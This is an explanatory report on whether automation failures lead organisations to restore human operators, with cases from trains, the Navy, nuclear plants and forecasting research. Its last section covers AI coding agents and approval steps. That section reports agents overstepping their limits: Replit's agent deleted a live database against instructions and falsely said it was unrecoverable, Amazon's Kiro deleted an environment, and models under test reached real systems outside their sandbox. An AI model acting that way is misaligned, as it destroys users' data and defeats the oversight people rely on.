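The Navy cut crews in the 2000s, expecting technology and new ways of working to let fewer sailors run a ship. It had begun to restore some posts before the collisions, and afterwards it promised to take staffing and fatigue more seriously. But in 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Navy still routinely sent ships to sea with fewer sailors than its own workload studies showed were needed. In November 2023 the Navy was short nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors on its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines. Recruiting has improved since, so the gap has probably narrowed. The Navy is also developing uncrewed ships.

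An admiral can order levers for every destroyer and eventually get them. Ordering more sailors does not work if too few have enlisted.

### A second person on the train

On the night of 5 July 2013, the lone engineer of a freight train carrying crude oil parked it on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, and went to a hotel. He had set seven hand brakes, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board later estimated that the train needed at least 17. The locomotives' air brakes held it at first. After a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train began to roll shortly before 1 a.m., derailed at 65 mph in the centre of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people.

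The railway, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, had started running trains with one person instead of two the year before the accident, and no automated system had taken over the second person's work. The safety board listed 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor maintenance and weak oversight, and said it could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A second person might have set more brakes, or gone back to the train after the fire. The railway sent an employee to the fire, but he was a track foreman who did not know how the locomotives' brakes worked.

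Within three weeks of the accident, Canada's transport department ordered railways to put at least two people on any train carrying dangerous goods in tank cars. The requirement then went into the permanent operating rules, where it has remained for over a decade. This was a reversal, since the law brought back a job that a railway had abolished, but it was a small one. Only one other federally regulated railway in Canada, an iron-ore line, was running trains with one person at the time. The large freight railways had kept two-person crews under their union agreements, so for them the rule protected a job that still existed.

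The American response took much longer. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a rule to require two-person crews, but admitted it had no conclusive statistics showing that two people were safer than one. Under a new administration, it withdrew the proposal in 2019 and said no rule was necessary. A court threw out that decision in 2021. Under another administration, the agency proposed a rule again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024. The rule exempts some small railways, and others can apply to run one-person trains if they submit a risk assessment. Railways challenged the rule in court.

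The railways argue that automatic braking systems now do much of the second person's job, and that lorries, their main competitors, have one driver. Unions reply that the second person deals with blocked crossings, broken equipment and injured colleagues. Neither argument depends much on the Lac-Mégantic accident. Most American freight trains already had two people on board, so the two-person rule mainly prevents a future cut. Even if the rule survives, two years is too short to call it lasting.

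### An engineer on every shift

The longest-lasting response followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on one of the plant's two reactors opened as designed and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to shut, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

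Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. The operators, misled by another instrument, thought the system was getting too full and cut the flow. More than a hundred alarms were going off. The leak continued for over two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had the crew close a backup valve. By then much of the reactor core had been without water, and about half of it melted.

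Although operators had overridden automatic cooling that was working, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that they needed more help, better training and clearer displays, rather than less power to intervene. From 1980, it required every plant to have a shift technical advisor, someone with an engineering or science education who could help the crew understand an unusual event. It also set minimum crew sizes, which for a plant with one operating reactor means at least four licensed operators on site, two of them senior. Later rules made operators train and take tests on simulators.

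The NRC had intended the advisor as a stopgap until operators were better qualified and control rooms better designed. Metro's manual driving was also supposed to be temporary, but the advisor has lasted three times as long. But since 1985 the NRC has let a suitably qualified senior operator double as the advisor, so a plant can meet the requirement without an additional person. Nobody had removed an engineer from the control room before the accident, so the advisor is a lasting addition of people rather than a return.

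The 1980s staffing rules may not apply to new reactors. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, has NRC approval for a control room in which three licensed operators would run up to twelve reactors, with no separate technical advisor. The company argued that its reactors could cool themselves safely without human help, and tested crews in a simulator to support this. In October 2024, the NRC proposed broader rules for advanced reactors. They would let each plant justify its own staffing, and would replace individually licensed operators with less closely regulated ones at the safest designs. Some developers of very small reactors want to run them remotely. Nobody is proposing to remove operators from the old plants, so the 1980s rules could stay in force for decades while applying to a shrinking share of reactors.

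### Conditions that helped people return

| Case | Was a machine's failure to blame? | What people gained | How long it has lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Yes, in train detection | Everyday driving | 2009 to 2024–25 | Pause |
| Navy ship controls | Partly; the touchscreens confused the crew | Physical throttles, more training | Since about 2020 | Small reversal, if it lasts |
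| Navy crews | No; fatigue and poor training | Some posts, many unfilled | Unclear | No clear restoration |
| Canadian freight trains | No; too few hand brakes | A second person on trains with dangerous goods | Since 2013 | Reversal at the few railways affected |
| American freight trains | No; the accident was in Canada | A legal minimum of two, with exceptions | Since 2024 | Too early to tell |
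| American nuclear plants | Partly; a stuck valve and a misleading light | Technical advisors, minimum crews, more training | Since 1980 | Lasting addition |

In every case someone had the power to order the change for the whole system or industry. Metro's managers could switch to manual driving without anyone's permission, and the Navy commands its own ships. Legal rules also last longer than advice. Canada's requirement is still in force, whereas EASA took less than two years to relax its recommendation of two people in the cockpit. But legal rules aren't permanent either, since the agency that wrote the American railway rule can also withdraw it when its leadership changes.

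The changes that worked quickly used people who were already there. Metro's operators were in the cab, and most Canadian freight trains had a second crew member. Nuclear plants had to recruit and train their technical advisors, but many engineers were available. The Navy didn't have spare sailors, which is probably the main reason it restored its ships' levers before it filled their crews.

The work also has to be slow enough for a person to help. Three Mile Island's operators had two hours when better advice could have helped, and a second crew member at Nantes would have had about as long before the train began to roll. The *McCain*'s crew had about three minutes, and the Navy gave them simpler controls instead of another person to consult. Knight Capital was losing money from the first second, so there was little point in bringing people back to approve orders.

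Extra operators cost money, so competition affects how long they stay after an accident. Navies don't compete for customers, and a subway has no rival on its own tracks. Many American nuclear plants in 1980 belonged to regulated monopolies that could pass the cost on to their customers. Railways compete with lorries, and they have fought hardest against minimum crew rules. A rule that covers every firm in an industry reduces competitive pressure to cut staff within that industry, but not pressure from other industries.

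These conditions do not guarantee that people will return. Airlines have a powerful regulator, two pilots in every cockpit and long stretches of flight slow enough to fly by hand, yet after Air France 447 the FAA only encouraged hand flying. One difference is that the autopilot was doing the everyday job well and was already compulsory at cruising altitude. The four accidents were chosen because people did return, so they cannot show how often the same conditions fail to bring people back.

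How long people stay in the job also depends on whether they work alongside the automation or replace it. Canada and the NRC added people and left the equipment running as before. Metro switched its automation off, which made journeys longer for every passenger and gave managers a reason to switch it back on. The owner of a nuclear plant with an extra engineer on shift has less reason to reverse the change.

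## Why do organisations keep machines that people distrust after a failure?

People often lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake, which helps explain why they expect accidents to bring operators back. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion and have mostly studied it in individuals making forecasts for small rewards. But organisations decide how many operators to employ, and they have different costs and more options than the people in these experiments.

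### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence, from five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read details of past business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. An algorithm, a statistical formula derived from hundreds of past students, made the same predictions from the same details.

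The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Another saw the algorithm's forecasts and the true results, a third saw the algorithm's forecasts alongside their own, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the algorithm's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each close forecast.

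People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. In the student task, people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the algorithm's. In two other experiments, where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, their errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm err put people off it in both tasks, and also when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the algorithm do better.

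The size of the effect varied a lot between experiments. The test statistics comparing people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who never saw the algorithm perform imply a correlation of about 0.38 in the first experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.23 in the experiment with a stranger's forecasts, and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the algorithm had its biggest advantage.

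In the first experiment, average confidence in the algorithm was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in themselves was not significantly lower after they had seen their own, larger errors. Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the difference. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly.

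Many people kept using the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Among participants in that experiment who thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform.

### How little control people ask for

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, looked for ways to reduce the aversion. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that the algorithm's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32 per cent chose to use the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73 per cent when they could overrule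 half of the forecasts.

An online experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust an algorithm's output. Of those who could change nothing, 47 per cent chose to use the algorithm. The share was 71 per cent when people could adjust the output by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. On average, people who chose the algorithm used only half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

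An organisation may therefore be able to reassure staff or customers who distrust a machine with a small change. The supervisor in the invented warehouse gained only the power to stop a single truck, but that might satisfy people who would otherwise want the drivers back. Such reassurance was useful in the experiments because people who relied on the algorithm made better forecasts. It would be dangerous if the machine had a serious fault and people accepted a stop button that they could not press in time. The experiments involved small sums and no danger, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to people who have just seen a fatal crash.

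### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found that people favoured advice from algorithms rather than avoiding it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. On average, those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it, and the others moved 30 per cent. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

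These results fit the earlier ones better than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not show people the algorithm making mistakes, and in the earlier experiments most people who had not seen the algorithm perform also chose it. People seem fairly willing to trust an algorithm until they see it fail.

People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on algorithmic advice less than the general public did. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found, comparing their experiments, that people were more willing to bet on an algorithm against a stranger than against themselves. Operators whose jobs are at risk may therefore distrust a machine more than anyone else does, but they seldom decide whether to keep it.

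Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, about half the size of the opposite effect in the weight experiment. They concluded that the aversion depends heavily on context and is changing quickly. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a second review, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and do not feel that the task calls for personal treatment. Few passengers need personal treatment from an autopilot, so if the review is right, their attitude should depend mostly on how capable they think it is. A convincing repair could restore their confidence in its ability.

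### Tests with newer AI systems

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes also put people off generative AI. The 577 participants saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

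Bids fell when the tool failed more often, as one would expect, but by less than the failures justified. A chance to earn 50 cents is worth 45 cents with a tool that works nine times in ten and 25 cents with one that works half the time. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6, because people bid far too little for the good tool and only slightly too little for the bad one. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool. The experiment offered no human alternative, so it cannot show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

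Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, one of them with a large language model, blatant mistakes made people avoid an algorithm, and did so more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. In the two experiments that included a human adviser, people avoided the human in much the same way after a blatant mistake.

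Machines sometimes do things that almost any bystander can see are wrong, such as driving into a closed road. A strong public reaction to such a mistake may not reflect a general preference for human operators, because a human driver who did the same thing would lose trust too.

Organisations may also ask AI systems whether to rely on a person or a machine. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models on such choices. When asked directly, every model rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms on average. But when the researchers showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm and asked them to bet on one, they chose the algorithm more often, although each was the better forecaster in half of the trials. When the task was predicting students'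 performance, they bet on the algorithm 70 per cent of the time. The main results come from models of mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about the systems that organisations use now.

### Fear of self-driving cars

The American motoring association AAA has repeatedly asked people whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2016, 75 per cent of drivers said yes, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017) put the figure at 78 per cent a year later, though 59 per cent also wanted some self-driving technology in their next car.

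The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars fell to 63 per cent later in 2017 and was back above 70 per cent by early 2019, a year after the Uber crash in Tempe (Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). AAA blamed the rise on recent high-profile accidents, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*. The rise is consistent with that explanation, but fear was no higher than in early 2016, two years before the crash.

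Later changes in fear fit the accidents less well. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* puts fear at 55 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. AAA published the 2023 figure in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise crash, so that crash cannot explain the largest rise in these figures. Fear was slightly lower in the first survey after the crash. By 2025 it had fallen to about 60 per cent, according to AAA.

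*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Seventy-one per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. Among the 5 per cent who had already ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Riding in one may reassure people, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have tried it.

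Robotaxi companies have grown in spite of this fear because they don't need most people to trust them. In the Pew survey, 23 per cent of adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable, which is about 60 million people, and Waymo gives roughly half a million rides a week. Frightened people can take another taxi without reducing the company's existing business. If they object to sharing the road with its cars, they have to do so through politics, and many may see little point. In a 2019 survey that found widespread wariness, 55 per cent of people still expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029 (Insurance Journal, 2019).

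In other industries, customers may not notice the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms more readily when they see neither the algorithm nor its errors, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. Airline passengers and small investors are in a similar position.

### What an operator is worth to a firm

Participants in the forecasting experiments could use the algorithm or their own judgement, which was free, and they could not repair the algorithm. A firm, however, has to pay operators even in years when nothing goes wrong, and it can usually change the machine.

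A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance of an accident in a given year, *L* the cost of that accident to the firm, *q* the share of such accidents that an operator would prevent, and *c* the yearly cost of the operator. A firm that cares only about its average costs gains from employing the operator if

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

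Suppose an accident would cost the firm $400 million, an operator would prevent half of such accidents, and staffing the post around the clock costs $1 million a year. The firm believes the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent. By that estimate, an operator would save an average of 0.5 × 0.001 × $400 million, or $0.2 million a year, which is less than the post costs, so the firm does not employ one.

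After the accident, the firm raises its estimate of the yearly chance of another to 1 per cent. An operator would now be worth $2 million a year, twice what the post costs. If nothing else had changed, the firm would have brought an operator back.

But engineers offer an automatic fix that removes 90 per cent of the risk for $0.1 million a year. That returns the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent and the operator's value to $0.2 million.

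| Choice after the accident | Average yearly loss from accidents | Yearly cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $4.0 million | None | $4.0 million |
| Hire an operator | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Buy the fix | $0.4 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Do both | $0.2 million | $1.1 million | $1.3 million |

The firm buys only the fix, even though it now estimates the danger to be ten times greater than it did before. It can make this decision without trusting the machine more than the public does.

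The calculation may also explain why a pause is common. If the fix takes a year to build, the operator is worth hiring only for that year. Even without a fix, the operator is worth the cost only while the firm estimates the yearly chance of an accident at more than 0.5 per cent. After several years without an accident, managers may decide that the 1 per cent estimate was too high and cut the post.

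### When the firm's sums mislead

The firm counts only its own losses. If the accident also did $3.6 billion of harm to other people, the total would be $4 billion, and an operator would prevent $2 million of harm a year even after the fix. Employing one would then be worthwhile for society but not for the firm. Lawsuits and fines can narrow this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm, but they cannot close it completely because a firm cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $400 million has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

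The fix may also work less well than the engineers hope. With these numbers, it has to remove at least half of the risk before keeping an operator costs more than it saves. If the chance that the fix does nothing is above 44 per cent, the firm should keep an operator until it knows whether the fix works. Such doubts are reasonable. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones again after a software update meant to stop them, and the people who estimate how well a fix works often belong to the organisation that underestimated the original danger.

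After the fix, all the remaining accidents together cost the firm an average of $0.4 million a year, so even an operator who prevented every one of them would not be worth $1 million. Defenders of human operators often point out that people can catch faults that no engineer foresaw. At the estimated level of risk, this ability does not justify the post, but unforeseen faults are a reason to doubt the 0.1 per cent, because risk estimates are least reliable for them. If the true figure were 0.3 per cent and an operator would catch nine in ten of those accidents, the post would just pay for itself.

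An operator can also cause accidents, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut the flow of cooling water, and this risk reduces the net benefit of having one. But many operators do useful work unrelated to accidents, such as helping passengers, and a firm may keep them for that reason alone.

### Speed, lost skills and cheaper rivals

When a machine does its damage faster than a person can react, *q* is close to zero and an operator isn't worthwhile under any plausible estimate of the danger. Knight Capital's router probably passed its account's limit in under a second. Speed explains a good deal about trading, but much less about trains or aircraft in cruise, where people often have a minute or more to react.

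Removing operators also makes them less useful later. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites later research that supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. If new or out-of-practice operators would prevent only a fifth of accidents instead of half, they would be worth $0.8 million a year to the invented firm immediately after the accident, and it would not hire them even if no fix existed. Training could improve their performance, but it adds to the cost, and the engineers may finish the fix first.

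A firm that has been removing operators for many years can therefore reach a point where bringing them back makes no financial sense, although keeping them would have. The Navy clearly wanted people and could not find them to fill its posts, but it is difficult to say how often firms have reached this point because few publish the options they rejected.

Competition pushes firms to do without an operator even when one is worth the money on average. Suppose two firms each face a 1 per cent yearly chance of the $400 million accident and have no fix, and only one hires an operator. The firm without an operator has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years with no accident, in which case it will have saved $10 million. It can spend that on lower prices or keep it as profit, and its managers will look more competent than their careful rivals, even though the rivals made the better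 decision.

A rival firm may not see keeping its machines as a gamble. An accident changes the risk estimates of the firm that had it more than those of its competitors, who can believe, sometimes correctly, that their machines are different. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the Washington Metro returned to automatic driving even though no rival ran trains on its tracks.

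### Blaming the nearest person

So far we have assumed that everyone blames the machine. If they blame the operator, the firm has less reason to raise its estimate of the machine's faults, and more reason to think that operators prevent few accidents. Both make hiring another operator look like a poor investment.

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

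Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described wider problems with the plant but said the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish points out that the operators had misleading information about the cooling water, and that the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

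She finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected as designed, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching a television show, so some of the blame was fair, but she had not designed the software or reduced the crew from two people to one.

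Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians who ran it. The technicians could tell that something had gone wrong only from patients' reports of pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

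Her account of how people talk after accidents is persuasive, but she chose the cases to illustrate the idea and did not study what organisations did next. Blaming operators can lead an organisation to train them better as easily as to remove them. Blame can also shift later, as it did when a French court blamed Air France and Airbus for the loss of Flight 447, but that took almost seventeen years, and the fines add almost nothing to what such an accident costs a company.

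Blame can give a firm a reason to employ someone. Suppose that having a person at the controls would halve the $400 million loss, because courts and customers would hold that person partly responsible. Before the fix, when the yearly chance of an accident is 1 per cent, that person would be worth $2 million a year to the firm even if they prevented no accidents. They would count as a restored operator in a headcount, though they might have little authority and no practice.

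## Have incidents with AI agents brought human approval back so far?

The usual way to keep a person in charge of an AI agent is an approval step, which makes the agent or its user wait for someone's consent before an action such as changing a file or filling in a web form. A programmer using a coding agent, for example, might have to click yes or no before it runs a certain command. Approval steps divide up the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people did badly, so that people do it in small pieces.

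Most of the evidence comes from programming, because people use agents most for that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public interface.

### How users loosened the controls

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn these requests off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

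Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and sometimes because the agent was slow or stuck.

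The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the person is seldom away for long. But the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In vendor data from jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than an hour. People were also less involved in harder work. They had some form of involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

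By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all approval questions switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point either switched them all off or told the program to stop asking about commands. Users were gradually giving up their role in approving actions because they found the questions tedious.

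### A second model instead of a person

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since a perfect reviewer would also accept 97 per cent if that many were safe. Better evidence is that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work.

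The company responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, replaces the person at most approval steps. Reading files and editing project files need no check. For most other actions, the classifier compares the command with the user's request and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or beyond the user's instructions. The classifier cannot see the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive one cannot affect its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

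Auto mode began as an option and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October Anthropic planned to extend it to most of its other Claude apps. Almost everyone at Anthropic had already switched to it, according to staff quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools.

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, which is direct evidence of fatigue.

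The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have required asking a person about every command.

However, the testers were paid to take part in a study and had nothing to lose. A programmer about to delete their own or a colleague's work would probably check more carefully. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, so it is weak evidence of how often either mode leads to harm.

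The classifier did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

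### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin got it back.

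The instruction to ask first was only text in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. The most important one automatically separated the database an agent works on from the one customers use, so that a mistake during development would no longer destroy live data. Replit also promised to make restoring from backups easier and to add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

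Separating the databases was a repair, and the planning mode gives users a little more control only if they choose it. The deletion doesn't seem to have slowed the move towards longer unattended work. Two months later, Replit released a new agent and advertised that it could work by itself for up to 200 minutes. Because the live data was now kept separate, the company could reasonably say that such work had become safer.

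### Amazon's outages

Amazon came closer to bringing back human approval. In mid-December 2025, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to calculate their costs. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on.

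Two people normally have to sign off Kiro's changes, but in this case the agent had the permissions of the engineer using it, who had wider access than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. The agent's change therefore went ahead without anyone being asked to approve it.

Amazon rejected the newspaper's account of the cause. Its spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It also said the interruption affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

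The two accounts can be reconciled. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, so the access controls were at fault. But few engineers would respond to a problem in a working service by deleting it. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent's action was also a main cause, which makes this an automation accident. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a reason to prefer blaming the access controls. The sources were unnamed employees, some of whom doubted the company's push to use such tools.

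AWS said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so a second person has to agree before an engineer, or an agent with that engineer's permissions, can reach them.

Amazon's shopping business had more outages in March 2026, including one in which customers could not complete purchases for nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, also from the Financial Times, described an internal meeting about a run of such incidents. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any change they had made with AI assistance. Amazon again disputed the role of AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI.

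The reported rule appears to give a decision back to people. It also places the review at a sensible point, because the reviewer checks one finished change instead of hundreds of separate commands. But outsiders know the rule only from press reports, so it is hard to tell how strictly Amazon applies it.

The rule also requires senior engineers to have time to spare. If one of them reviews four AI-assisted changes a day from each of six colleagues, at 20 minutes per change, the reviews take eight hours, the whole working day. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more changes, which would raise the reviewing time to ten hours. The senior engineer would have to hurry, and approval fatigue would shift from the colleagues to their better-paid reviewer.

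Amazon's other policies made this harder. The company announced about 30,000 office job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, and it reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon denied. The cuts could be an alternative explanation to AI, since outages could have increased without any agent if fewer people were looking after the same systems. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* shows that the company is also recruiting junior staff, who would need someone else's approval under the reported rule.

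### Amazon's doubts about human reviewers

Three months after the reported rule, Eric Brandwine, an engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on human approval. He told The Register that people have too high an opinion of their own work and "are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*).

The argument against relying on human approval is mainly about the volume of decisions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* lists alarm fatigue, the difficulty of making the same decision repeatedly, and the normalisation of deviance, in which people who get away with a shortcut come to treat it as the proper procedure. Brandwine preferred automated rules about what an agent may do. The Next Web adds that Google, Microsoft and IBM take a similar view.

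The December outage partly supports this. If Kiro's permissions had excluded deleting a live environment, preventing the outage would not have depended on anyone being alert. But requiring a second engineer to approve the change would probably have prevented it too.

This doesn't mean that Amazon dropped the sign-off rule. Brandwine was speaking about governing agents in general, and a company could let software decide on thousands of small actions while still wanting an experienced person to read a change before it reaches customers.

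### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well a model could break into computers. AI companies and governments run these tests many thousands of times on simulated networks, usually with the model's normal safeguards switched off, and nobody approves each step.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in the summer that models under test had escaped a sealed environment, which led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' real systems. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left internet access open.

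On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own testing. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went outside the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 such actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents together.

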